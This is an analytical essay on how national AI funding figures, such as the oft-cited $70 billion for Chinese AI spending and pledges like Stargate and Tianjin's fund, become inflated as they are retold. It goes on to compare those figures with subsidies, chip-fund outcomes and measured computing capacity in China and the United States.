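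A signed contract is better evidence than a named payer, because someone can enforce it. OpenAI's lease in August 2026 was a firmer commitment than anything the companies had said at the White House. Construction is better evidence still. It had begun at Abilene before the announcement, so in January 2025 the first few billion dollars were more likely to be spent than the rest. Even construction is no guarantee, as the University of Edinburgh found with its £31 million building.

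For public money, a budget allocation matters most. The UK's AI Research Resource is an unusually clear example because £300 million of its funding had an allocation and £500 million did not. The new government kept the £300 million and dropped the rest. Allocated money can still be paid out slowly, as Germany's figures show, but the €1.5 billion missing there had no allocation either.

A funding promise can be checked if it has a deadline. Stargate's four-year period ends in January 2029, and the German strategy's ended in 2025. Some announcements have no deadline. In June 2026 France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, promised an additional €655 million for AI in a video on social media, according to Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026). The money would come under France 2030, an existing investment plan, and would support computing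 capacity, research and companies.

The government presented its 2027 budget bill on 1 October. Boero (2026), in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, found no article devoted to AI in the bill and no clear sign of the €655 million. France 2030 has its own funds, so the money may be in that plan under another heading. If so, it is hard to see how it was additional.

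## How inflated figures enter policy arguments

A careful reader of a funding announcement can check who is supposed to pay and by when. People in other countries who cite the sum to argue for bigger budgets of their own tend to leave out those details. The best-known figure for Chinese AI spending never had them, because it came from an American general who gave no source.

### Seventy billion dollars

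On 26 July 2018, Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, said at a breakfast in Washington that China aimed to have a domestic AI industry with $150 billion "in cash" by 2030, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. She estimated "the total spending for artificial intelligence systems in China" at $12 billion in 2017 and said it would grow to at least $70 billion by 2020.

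The $150 billion was a target for the size of the industry, not money that anyone had. The $70 billion is harder to interpret because Jamieson didn't explain the estimate. Acharya and Arnold later noted that she had not mentioned research, or even public money. "Total spending" on AI systems sounds like a market estimate, which would include what Chinese banks, shops, factories and police forces pay for AI products, but that is only a guess. Spending would have had to grow by about 80 percent a year to rise from $12 billion to $70 billion in three years.

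Jamieson also told the audience to "go compare what we're spending to what China is spending". Journalists who tried gave conflicting figures for US spending. Pawlyk (2018), in *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence*, an article on Military.com, wrote that the Pentagon was spending "hundreds of millions" on AI. She also cited the analytics company Govini, which put Pentagon spending on emerging technologies at $7.4 billion in fiscal 2017. About a third of that was for AI, or roughly $2.5 billion, several times the first figure. On the same day, The Next Web (2018), a technology news site, put US spending at "a couple billion". None of these figures included what American companies spent on AI.

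Other writers repeated the estimate without its qualifiers. Defense Daily reported that "China spent $12 billion on AI in 2017" and attributed this to Jamieson, but left out that the figure was an estimate and that it concerned AI systems.

A year later, on 31 July 2019, The Hill published a much more specific comparison in *America is in an AI fight for its life*, an opinion article by Dan Wood, an army officer, and Bradley Bowman, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. They wrote that "it is estimated" that China's AI spending would reach at least $70 billion by 2020, without naming Jamieson, while the Pentagon planned to invest about $4 billion in AI research and development in fiscal 2020. This compared projected AI spending by everyone in China with the research budget of one US department.

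Wood and Bowman did warn that Beijing's budget numbers were unreliable, but the $70 billion figure didn't come from Beijing. A rough check would have shown that it couldn't be government research funding for AI, because Chinese governments spent about $63 billion on R&D of every kind in 2018, by the count Acharya and Arnold later published.

### Tianjin, two pledges and a House paper

People started comparing Tianjin's fund with Western budgets within days of its launch. Acharya and Arnold cite a South China Morning Post headline from May 2018 that described the $16 billion fund as "dwarfing" the EU's plan to spend $1.78 billion. The EU meant to provide its sum from its own budget over three years, while Tianjin's was a total that the city hoped banks and companies would supply.

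Politico compared the same fund with US federal AI research in 2019, the kind of comparison that Colvin, Babou and colleagues objected to that year. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, went further and listed the fund under government spending. It wrote that Tianjin "plans to invest $16 billion in its local AI industry", alongside a $30 billion state venture fund for AI and related technologies, $5 billion from a single province and $2 billion for an industrial park in Beijing. These amounts add up to $53 billion of "government programs", but the total mixes fund targets with a property development, and none of the amounts is for a single year.

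Michael Kratsios, then the US government's chief technology officer, called such comparisons "apples-to-oranges", according to the South China Morning Post's *US tech chief*. He pointed out that America's largest technology companies had spent about six times as much on AI research as their foreign rivals in the previous year. Kratsios had a record to defend, so he had reason to prefer a measure that favored the United States. But he was right that a comparison of total spending has to include companies on both sides. The article's headline still warned that China was threatening America's lead.

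*Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is a more careful case. Its author, Gregory Allen, had visited China four times in the second half of 2018 and was trying to correct American misconceptions. He acknowledged that China did not disclose what its national and local governments spent on AI, but wrote that the total was "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars". As evidence, he cited at least two regional governments that had each committed to invest 100 billion yuan, or about $14.7 billion.

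Two such sums total $29.4 billion, which would justify "tens of billions" if the governments had committed the money. But Tianjin had said that most of its 100 billion would come from others, and Shanghai's fund began operating in August 2019 with a tenth of its target.

Allen also didn't say what period the figure covered. It is plausible as a ten-year total, because public AI research spending at the rate Acharya and Arnold estimated for 2018 would come to between $20 billion and $84 billion over a decade. It is far too high as an annual figure, but readers who had recently heard a general predict $70 billion for 2020 could easily have read it that way.

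Allen did give time periods in a later comparison, in remarks quoted in an article on CSET's website. He said Shanghai planned to spend $15 billion on AI over ten years, while the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was spending $2 billion over five. That is $1.5 billion a year against $0.4 billion. He concluded that the federal government was at risk of "being outspent by a provincial government of China". But DARPA is only one agency, and the federal government planned about $4.9 billion of unclassified AI research for fiscal 2020, more than three times Shanghai's yearly figure. Shanghai's fund was also going to buy shares in companies, not pay for research.

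The most drastic change of subject came in a House of Representatives white paper on AI that cited spending figures for R&D as a whole. *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018) followed hearings on AI held that year by the House subcommittee on information technology, which Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, led. Hurd and Kelly warned that American leadership in AI was no longer guaranteed. They wrote that the United States had led the world in R&D spending in 2015 with $497 billion, that China's R&D spending had risen by 200 percent between 2000 and 2015, and that the US National Science Board expected China to overtake the United States by the end of 2018.

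These figures cover company and government research in every field, from cancer drugs to car engines. Yet Hurd and Kelly described the chart beside this passage as showing "China's rapidly growing investment in AI".

Reporters made the same substitution on the day the paper came out, 25 September 2018. Roll Call's *China Will Close Artificial Intelligence Gap by End of 2018, Lawmakers Warn* (2018) supported its headline only with totals for all R&D. The Next Web's *China will outspend US on AI research by end of 2018* (2018) presented the totals as AI research spending in its headline, then as a comparison with federal AI research in its text. The second change left out companies, which pay for most of the R&D in both countries. Nextgov's *U.S. Must Keep Artificial Intelligence Edge to Keep Security Threats in Check* (2018) reported that powers like China were drastically increasing their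 investment "in the technology".

Hurd and Kelly's main recommendation was more federal spending on research, and witnesses had told them that federal research budgets were flat while other governments raised theirs. The trend in total R&D is a reasonable argument for that recommendation, and describing the trend accurately would not have weakened the argument. But the trend can't show how much China was putting into AI.

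### What changes in the retelling

In each of these cases the figure changed in some of the same four ways.

| Case | Many years become one | A target or forecast becomes spending | Mixed money becomes public money | Technology in general becomes AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The $70 billion | No, it was a forecast for one year | Yes, by 2020 | Yes | Not quite: AI products became AI research |
| Tianjin's fund | Yes, when compared with annual budgets | Yes | Yes | Partly, as some of the money was for smart devices and older industries |
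| "Tens of billions" | Possibly, since Allen gave no period | Yes | Yes | Partly, for the same reason |
| The House paper | No | Yes, a forecast for 2018 became a headline | Yes, in The Next Web | Yes |

These changes inflate a sum by very different amounts. Treating a ten-year fund as one year's spending makes the annual figure ten times too large. Counting outside investors' money as the government's makes the government's contribution look three to five times larger than it is, if the government supplies the usual 20 to 30 percent of the fund. Treating a fund's target as the amount it had raised inflated the figure about threefold in 2018, and inflates it by less today.

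Treating all research as AI research is usually the biggest error. Acharya and Arnold estimated that AI made up between 1 and 10 percent of Chinese public research in 2018. If its share of all Chinese research was similar, the House paper's chart overstated Chinese AI spending by a factor of ten to a hundred. The error is also hard to notice because total R&D is a respectable official statistic.

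The American figure in the comparison also changes, usually to a smaller one. Writers compare the Chinese sums with the Pentagon's research budget, one agency's programme or the nearly $1 billion of civilian research, but seldom with everything Americans spend on AI. For the $70 billion claim, the choice of American figure matters as much as the errors in the Chinese one. If Jamieson's estimate did describe a market, the right comparison was with the American market for AI systems, which no article in this chain mentioned.

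Jamieson said "total spending", Pawlyk quoted her accurately, and Wood and Bowman left out her name and one word. Nobody needed to invent anything. Each step looks like ordinary paraphrase, and a reader who checked it only against the previous step would find little wrong.

### How far the correction travelled

Acharya and Arnold published their estimate of a few billion dollars a year in December 2019. In a footnote, they traced the $70 billion figure to Jamieson's speech and cited Wood and Bowman's article as an example of people mistaking it for public research money. Newspapers and technology sites in several countries quickly picked up the estimate. South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* explained that the lower estimate, if accurate, would undercut some of the assumptions behind American calls for more AI funding.

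Even coverage of the correction repeated the error. MIT Technology Review opened with the $70 billion figure, a number that "floats around Washington" for what "the Chinese government is projected to spend on AI", although Jamieson had never attributed it to the government. Computing's *China is not dramatically outspending the US government on AI research* said she was talking about spending on "AI research", then quoted her words about AI systems.

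MIT Technology Review also corrected its article to be more cautious about China's military spending on AI, according to a note at the end. Acharya and Arnold had very little evidence on that part of the total, but the article still suggests that the United States might be outspending China on military AI.

In 2018, The Next Web repeated the $70 billion figure, and two months later it mistook total R&D for AI research. On 6 December 2019, it responded that the budget figure was beside the point (The Next Web, 2019). It also told readers that China doesn't release information about its government spending, but Acharya and Arnold had started from the Chinese finance ministry's published accounts, though these don't separate out AI.

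Eight months after the correction, the old number reappeared in a worse form. Tilley (2020), in *Assessing the Chinese People's Liberation Army's Surreptitious Artificial Intelligence Build-Up*, an entry in an online essay contest, offered the figures as evidence of the Chinese military's confidence in AI. Richard Tilley was a strategist in the Office of the Secretary of Defense but wrote in a personal capacity. He described the sums as Beijing's funding, "which the U.S. Department of Defense estimated" at $12 billion in 2017 and "as much as $70 billion in 2020".

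One general's remark had become a departmental estimate, a minimum was now presented as a maximum, and total spending in China had become government spending, apparently on military AI. Tilley then divided the $4.9 billion that Washington planned to spend on unclassified AI research by the estimated $70 billion, and wrote that the United States was devoting "just seven percent of Beijing's investment". The same $4.9 billion is between 58 and 245 percent of Acharya and Arnold's estimate for 2018, which ranges from $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion.

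Tilley's endnote for the $70 billion figure cites Pawlyk's July 2018 article. The article accurately reports what Jamieson said, so it had no error to correct, and a reader who goes straight to it won't see the correction published elsewhere. One essay doesn't show how often people kept using the figure, but Tilley was a professional in the field and had the correction available.

The article on CSET's website explains that the $138 million in the Institute for Defense Analyses' 2020 study is only the spending that Colvin and colleagues could compare with American spending, and adds that China may be spending more than it has announced. But it also calls the missing data "certainly deliberate obfuscation", which goes well beyond the evidence. Chinese cities have their own reasons for announcing large sums, and central government grants are hard to classify in both China and the United States.

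By 2021 the debate and the headlines had moved to lower figures. CSET's study of military contracts led to the South China Morning Post article *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research*, which put Chinese military spending on AI at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year. The article gave earlier estimates for the Pentagon of $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion on AI, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems.

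China is ahead only if the Pentagon's figure for autonomous systems is left out. CSET counted Chinese contracts "related to AI or autonomy", so the closer comparison adds the Pentagon's AI and autonomy figures, for a total of $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. This doesn't prove that the Pentagon was ahead, because some autonomous systems may appear in both American figures and the Chinese estimates are weak. The newspaper had the corrected numbers but still chose a narrow American figure.

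Some analysts did take the lower estimates into account. In a study of generative AI, the threat intelligence company Recorded Future judged that China's central government funding probably trails US federal investment by a small margin. That is much closer to Acharya and Arnold's conclusion than to Tilley's.

### Newer versions

Some recent American arguments do not rely on a Chinese total. *Army Leaders Embrace AI for Command Decisions* (October 2025), another Military.com article, attributed the US military's interest in AI to "China's massive investments". But it then cited figures showing far more private AI investment in the United States than in China in 2024, $109.1 billion compared with $9.3 billion.

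Those totals leave out much of what the Chinese state invests. Beraja and colleagues' data imply that government funds put about $18 billion a year into companies with some connection to AI in the decade to 2023. Adding that to the private figure gives about $27 billion, a quarter of the American total. The sum is crude because it combines different years and definitions, but a better estimate would have to be $80 billion higher to reverse the comparison.

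At a May 2026 hearing, a senator compared AI to the nuclear race and said the Chinese were "about 6 to 12 months behind us" (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). This is an estimate of capability rather than spending, so the errors that affected the $70 billion figure don't apply to it.

American coverage described the national venture capital guidance fund that China announced in 2025 as a $138 billion "AI fund". Over the fund's 20-year life, the full sum would be about $7 billion a year, including about $0.7 billion from the central government, and it would cover many technologies besides AI. Quoting the $138 billion as China's public spending on AI treats a planned total as money spent, leaves out the 20-year period, and counts private investment and funding for other technologies as public AI spending.

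Europeans have used Stargate in a similar way. When Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France in February 2025, he compared it with the American project. The comparison favors France after adjusting for population, since the French pledges come to roughly €1,600 for each of about 68 million people, against about $1,500 per American from Stargate's $500 billion. But both totals are amounts that investors might eventually spend, so the per-person figures do not show actual spending.

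Stargate's figure went through one of the four changes on launch day, when Trump changed the investors' "up to" $500 billion to "at least" $500 billion. Tilley had made the opposite change, from "at least" to "as much as", and both men kept the round number. Because the OECD's database lists the $500 billion as a US initiative, a European or Chinese ministry that wants a bigger budget can cite this mostly private money as American policy.

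### Who gains from a large rival figure

Jamieson was promoting the Air Force's forthcoming strategy for intelligence and surveillance, which depended heavily on AI. According to Defense Daily, she told her audience that the service wasn't prepared for a contest with a major power. A large Chinese funding figure made the case for the strategy more urgent. Hurd and Kelly wanted attention from a distracted Congress and White House. They wrote that China's rise in AI should shock both into action, according to Axios' *Sounding an AI alarm in Congress over China* (2018).

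In November 2019, the National Security Commission on AI reported that China was investing more in AI than the United States. A month later, Acharya and Arnold found no sign of a dramatic gap between the two governments' AI spending. The commission later recommended spending $32 billion a year on civilian AI research. MIT Technology Review, citing the news site OneZero, described fear of China as a primary tool the Pentagon used to recruit help from technology companies.

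Firms that sell military AI also benefit when Congress believes that a rival is far ahead in spending. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes a campaign by defence technology firms and their investors to change how the Pentagon buys. Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, published a 7,000-word manifesto, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has called for deregulation while investing more than $1 billion in the sector. These demands don't depend on a particular Chinese figure.

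Chinese officials have no reason to object when foreign reports overstate their funding. A vice-mayor who announces a 100 billion yuan fund to attract companies, for example, is unlikely to correct a foreign newspaper that treats the money as already available.

The people who used these figures may have believed them. A general can want a larger budget and still believe the estimate her staff gave her. The incentive mainly affects how carefully people check a number, since they look harder at one that hurts their case. Wood and Bowman questioned the reliability of China's official budget, which would have made their $70 billion figure look too high, but they didn't question the $70 billion.

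### Rough figures as fair warning

People who use these figures can reasonably argue that a rough estimate that errs on the high side is prudent, because underestimating a military rival could be far more dangerous than overestimating it. China doesn't publish its military research budget, and outsiders can't wait for an audit before deciding how to respond. The warning also turned out to be broadly right, since China became the other leading power in AI.

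Secrecy increases the uncertainty, especially for defence. In 2018, an American official could fairly have said that Chinese spending on military AI research might be several times higher than any figure in the public record.

But secrecy doesn't make every number equally plausible. Acharya and Arnold's upper figure of $8.4 billion already counts all unexplained spending in the science budget as military. To reach $70 billion, China would have needed about $60 billion more in hidden spending on AI research, nearly as much as its governments reported for all R&D. They also point out that Beijing has been pushing to raise research spending, which gives officials more reason to exaggerate the total than to hide part of it.

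A high figure isn't automatically the cautious choice either, because the policies adopted in response can do harm. Experts cited by MIT Technology Review warned that the fear of losing to China could draw American money away from fundamental research and towards military AI. They also expected it to encourage sweeping export controls that hurt American firms, and limits on the international collaboration behind many of the field's advances. Some of those policies may be right for other reasons, but a nonexistent spending gap doesn't justify them.

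An inflated figure matters most when someone uses it to decide how much to spend. Jamieson's warning that China was serious about AI would have held up without any figure. Taken literally, Tilley's seven percent means Washington needed to multiply its AI research budget by fourteen to keep pace, when it may already have been spending more than Beijing.

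## What funding shows about national capability

Even an exact figure for a government's AI spending in a year, with the right period, the right definition and no money counted twice, would measure what went into the country's AI effort. People who cite such a figure as proof of strength are making a claim about what that effort produced.

In 2019 testimony to a US congressional commission (*China's Current Capabilities, Policies, and Industrial Ecosystem in AI*, which CSET has put online), Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, separated inputs such as money and trained people from outputs such as papers, patents and products. He considered "national AI capabilities" too fuzzy a concept for a single score, so he also compared China and the United States by layer, from chips up to applications, and by type of AI, such as computer vision and language processing. He judged that China was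 not poised to overtake the United States in AI technology.

The vagueness of the term "AI" also affects spending figures. A country could lead the world in face recognition while importing every chip that runs it, and an average of its abilities in face recognition and chipmaking would describe neither. Similarly, a total that combines spending on a chip factory and a language laboratory describes neither investment.

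Governments also want different things from AI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI to use and were supporting everything from chips to applications. He said they were not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can (Chan, 2026). If he is right, the quality of China's best models is a poor measure of whether its funding worked.

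### Support that announcements leave out

Announced figures usually overstate what a government spends on AI, but they leave out some of the ways it can help companies.

Tax relief is the clearest case. China lets companies deduct twice their qualifying research costs from taxable profit. At the ordinary 25 percent rate, a company that spends 100 million yuan on research cuts its tax bill by 50 million yuan instead of 25 million. The state gives up the extra 25 million without voting a budget for it. The total depends on how much companies spend, so nobody can announce it in advance. A start-up gets little from the rule until it makes a profit.

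The United States does the same for chip factories, on a larger scale. The CHIPS and Science Act appropriated $53 billion and also created a tax credit for building and equipping chip plants, which Congress raised from 25 to 35 percent in 2025. The credit has no overall ceiling. If chipmakers invested $200 billion in qualifying plants, it would cost $70 billion, more than the act appropriated.

Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia also support AI by paying up to half the power bill of data centres that run on Chinese chips, according to Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the computing equipment at Huawei's Horinger data centre, one of the largest in Inner Mongolia, can draw about 170 megawatts. Running at full power all year, a site that size would use about 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours. At an assumed price of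 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, half the bill would be about 300 million yuan, or $42 million, a year. Much of that would only make up for the extra power that Chinese chips need to do the same work.

The grid that supplies the discounted power costs far more than the discount. An article carried by Magzter, a digital newsstand, cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that China will spend about $560 billion on grid projects in the five years to 2030. It also cites a Goldman Sachs prediction that by then China will have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity, roughly three times what all the world's data centres are expected to need. Counts of AI funding leave out transmission lines, though a country needs to connect its data centres to power before it can use its chips. They also leave out cheap land, because a city that sells a site below its value records less income rather than an expense.

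Some cities also issue computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for renting AI chips. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of them in 2025, but their actual cost depends on how many companies redeem them.

Announcements of state bank lending can overstate or understate government support for AI. In January 2025 Bank of China announced at least one trillion yuan ($138 billion) of financial support for the AI industry over five years, according to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025). If all of it were loans, companies would have to repay them, and the subsidy would be only the discount on the interest. If the bank lent the money evenly over the five years, so that half was outstanding on average, and charged one percentage point less than a commercial lender, the subsidy would be 5 billion yuan a year, or 25 billion in all, a fortieth of the announced amount.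 But other state banks can lend to AI companies on equally good terms without announcing it.

Governments also buy AI. Beraja and colleagues put Chinese government purchases of AI at about $5.6 billion a year, roughly the top of the CSET range for civilian public AI research in 2018. That figure excludes purchases by state-owned companies. Earlier work by some of the same economists found that government orders for face-recognition systems stimulated innovation at the companies that supplied them, so this spending may build more capability than one would expect from purchases.

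Nobody has added up these channels for AI alone, but estimates exist for industry as a whole. Semafor's *IMF urges China to halve industrial subsidies* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund puts Chinese industrial subsidies at about 4 percent of GDP. In an economy of about 140 trillion yuan, that is about 5.6 trillion yuan, more than four times the government's entire science budget.

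The OECD (2026) started from the companies instead of the governments. It estimated the grants, tax concessions and cheap finance that 525 of the world's largest industrial firms received between 2005 and 2024. Chinese firms got three to eight times as much support as firms in OECD countries, depending on the region. BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland research institute, breaks down the Chinese figure for 2024:

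| Type of support | Share of Chinese firms' sales, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Loans and other finance on better than market terms | 1.7% |
| Government grants | 0.8% |
| Tax concessions | 0.6% |
| Total | 3.1% |

Grants are the part of the help most likely to appear in a public document, but they make up only about a quarter of the total. The average for all 525 firms, including Chinese ones, was 1.3 percent.

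China's government rejected the OECD's findings, according to SCMP's *China rejects OECD report*. Zhu and Guo, two economists at the Chinese finance think tank CF40, gave a more detailed reply in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*. They looked at more than 5,300 listed companies and argued that the growth of China's newer industries now depends more on companies' own profits and share sales than on cheap credit. That may well be true of listed companies, which are the ones that succeeded. It is a weaker argument about state support in general, because the state also buys shares and supplies most of the new money for Chinese venture funds.

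The OECD's sample includes chipmakers but is otherwise mostly heavy industry and manufacturing, so its percentages can't be applied to a company that trains language models. It is safer to infer that AI announcements could leave out a large amount of support.

### What government money did for AI firms

Subsidies can raise companies' sales without making them more productive. The OECD linked subsidies to about 22 percent of the market share that growing firms gained over two decades, and to 60 percent for Chinese firms, but found no significant gains in productivity or profitability.

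Beraja and colleagues have the best evidence on AI companies specifically. They traced Chinese government funds' money to 9,623 AI firms and counted the AI software each firm had produced before it received any investment and again by the end of 2023. They compared firms backed by government funds with firms backed by private funds and firms backed by neither. For firms with no investor, they used the third year after founding as the starting point, since venture money typically arrives then.

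Government and private funds both preferred firms that had already produced more software than average, but government funds chose weaker ones. By the time of investment, the privately backed firms had produced about three times as much software as the government-backed firms. After the investment, software output at the government-backed firms rose by around 500 percent, a larger increase than at the privately backed firms.

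The private funds' firms still ended up with more software in total. For example, if a government-backed firm grew from 2 products to 12 and a privately backed firm grew from 6 to 30, the government-backed firm would have the higher growth rate (500 percent against 400), but the private one would have added more products (24 against 10). A summary that quoted only the 500 percent would mislead readers about which firm was producing more.

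Of the AI firms in the data, 4,115 received money from both government and private funds, and the government invested first in about 71 percent of those cases. Private money was much more likely to follow when a government fund had picked the firm itself than when the money had arrived through an intermediate fund. The effect was strongest for firms that had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues conclude that private investors were responding more to the government's choice of company, as a sign of where policy was heading, than to the money itself.

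This pattern is evidence against the view that the funds simply wasted their money or gave it to friends, because officials who picked firms at random or for bribes would be unlikely to produce it. Firms backed by a fund from their own region also went on to produce more software than firms backed by outside funds, although the two groups had looked much the same beforehand.

The study wasn't an experiment, however, so a firm that officials meant to give contracts to might have grown without the investment, and private funds might have followed the contracts. Software counts also treat minor updates and major products alike. Beraja and colleagues suggest that private investors may have been partly buying political connections, and they say more evidence is needed on whether the returns justified the cost, a caution that SCCEI repeats. The study supports the claim that $184 billion produced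 more software at the firms that got it, but it wasn't designed to test whether China would have had less AI overall without the funds.

### What the chip fund bought

China's national chip fund has had more time and money to produce results than any of the AI funds. Its three phases, in 2014, 2019 and 2024, raised a total of about 687 billion yuan ($98 billion).

Wang credits the fund's first phase with anchoring national champions along the whole supply chain, including SMIC, which makes chips for other companies, the memory maker YMTC and the equipment maker NAURA. Some of these companies are older than the fund (SMIC dates from 2000). Still, by 2025 China was mass-producing Huawei's Ascend AI chips at home. Recorded Future cites reports that about 40 percent of them were usable, up from 20 percent a year earlier.

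In 2022 China's anti-corruption authorities began investigating Ding Wenwu, the fund's general manager, and several executives of the company that managed its investments. Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate that the fund had supported, defaulted on its bonds in 2020. In 2025 a court gave Unigroup's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for embezzlement and other crimes.

Unigroup, the source of the worst scandal, was also the parent company of YMTC, one of the fund's clearest successes, so neither outcome is much use for predicting the other. Corruption made the industry more expensive to build, but it didn't stop the factories from working.

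It is harder to judge how much capability the money bought. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI, the group Somala and Bye belong to, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. The gap may still widen even though each phase of the fund was larger than the one before.

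American export controls explain much of this. They keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so more funding can't buy them. The controls also make the fund more valuable than its output suggests, because a country that can't import the best chips is much better off with inferior ones than with none. The fund looks like a success as insurance and a disappointment as a way to catch up, and a reader couldn't infer either result from the total alone.

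### Public and private money in 2026

In the United States, public money is a very small part of what pays for AI. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up what four technology companies expect to spend this year on buildings, chips and other equipment:

| Company | Expected capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
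| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The federal government put its AI research budget for fiscal 2025, including defence, at $4.2 billion, which these companies now spend in less than two days. In October Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion, more than that entire federal budget, because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

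The comparison isn't exact, because Amazon's total includes warehouses and some of the data centres are outside the United States. Research grants also pay for things that data-centre spending doesn't, such as training doctoral students. But even if only half of the spending were for AI in the United States, federal research funding would equal little more than 1 percent of that half. The $46 billion that the Pentagon wanted for AI computing would change the proportion, but Congress hasn't approved it.

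In China, by contrast, government could supply more than half of AI capital spending in 2025, according to a Bank of America forecast, and its share is large even if the state telecoms operators count as companies. But the forecast for all Chinese AI capital spending that year, at most $98 billion, was less than the about $114 billion that the four American companies spent between July and September alone.

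Public spending may account for most AI funding in China, but it accounts for only about 1 percent in the United States. Comparing only government spending will therefore make China look stronger than comparing total spending would.

Recorded Future warns that the standard data on private AI investment in China probably include deals by government funds, so adding guidance-fund investment to the private total would count some of it twice.

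### Measuring computing capacity

Analysts don't have to infer capability from money. They can look for the computers.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate how much computing equipment Huawei's Horinger site could support. Because AI servers produce a great deal of heat, Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units on each building and worked out how much equipment they could cool. The campus has three zones of almost identical buildings, but those in the north zone had far too little cooling for AI servers. That left four buildings, with room for 286 megawatts of equipment. Three of the four appeared to be operating, based on moving fans and water vapour above the cooling towers.

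Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's estimated chip sales to work out which chips would have been available when each building opened. They estimated that Horinger has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of Nvidia's H100, the usual standard for comparison, so Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much.

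The estimate for Horinger is highly uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. But the conclusion holds across that whole range, and conclusions drawn from most spending estimates are not this robust. The method also excludes the north zone, which someone relying on a press release and counting buildings would have wrongly included.

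Chip counts can be misleading, much like funding figures. Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips each do about 2.5 times the work of an H100, and the 105,000 newer chips at Horinger match about 32,000 B200s or B300s.

Different measures of computing give very different gaps between the two countries:

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre power, all uses, 2026 | 56 GW | over 24 GW | about 2 to 1 |
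| Share of the world's AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 7 to 1 |
| One leading AI site, H100-equivalents | about 1.1 million (Colossus 2) | 81,000 (Horinger) | 14 to 1 |
| AI computing power produced by the leading chip designer, 2026 | Nvidia | Huawei | about 25 to 1 |

The power figures come from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centres individually. It reports that earlier published estimates of China's capacity differed by a factor of 15. Power makes China look strongest because it includes ordinary data centres and ignores how much work the chips do per watt. The last row makes China look weakest because Nvidia also sells to the rest of the world. The 7 to 1 ratio of AI computing acquired is the most useful measure of national capability.

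Smuggled chips make China's computing capacity harder to measure. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its separate database of chip owners excludes smuggled chips (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*). The Federal Reserve (2026) likewise treats the data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound.

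A country may not use all the computing capacity it has built. Wang writes that many Chinese data centres built since 2023 have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and that officials and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. Everlyn and colleagues call the belief that China's data centres are empty a lazy assumption. Both could be right about different places, because remote sites built for a subsidy have fewer customers than those near Beijing. In the district around Horinger, about 76 percent of server racks are reportedly in use.

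Data centres also show the gap between what is announced and what is running. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai was reported to have finished a 1-gigawatt data centre containing only Chinese chips and to have switched part of it on (James, 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). A full gigawatt would be several times the size of Horinger, but Cottier and Bye's broad search found only two other Chinese sites likely to match Horinger. Unless their search missed Z.ai's site, the part that is running must be small.

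### Strong models with less money

Computing capacity is still an input in Ding's sense, though it is much better evidence of capability than money is. The countries are far closer in the quality of their best models, the output that gets the most attention, than a ratio of 7 to 1 suggests.

*US vs China*, a website that collects comparisons of the two countries, cites Stanford's AI Index for a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the top American and Chinese models in 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in 2023. The 2023 figures match scores on fixed exams, while the 2026 figure appears to come from Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The gap has clearly narrowed, but the size of the drop is less exact than it looks. Recorded Future estimated in May 2025 that Chinese models were three to six months behind.

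DeepSeek is the best-known case. In January 2025 this Chinese company released R1, a model that competed with OpenAI's best at the time, and Nvidia lost $593 billion of market value the following week. DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, so the targets of government guidance funds would not have led an analyst to expect R1.

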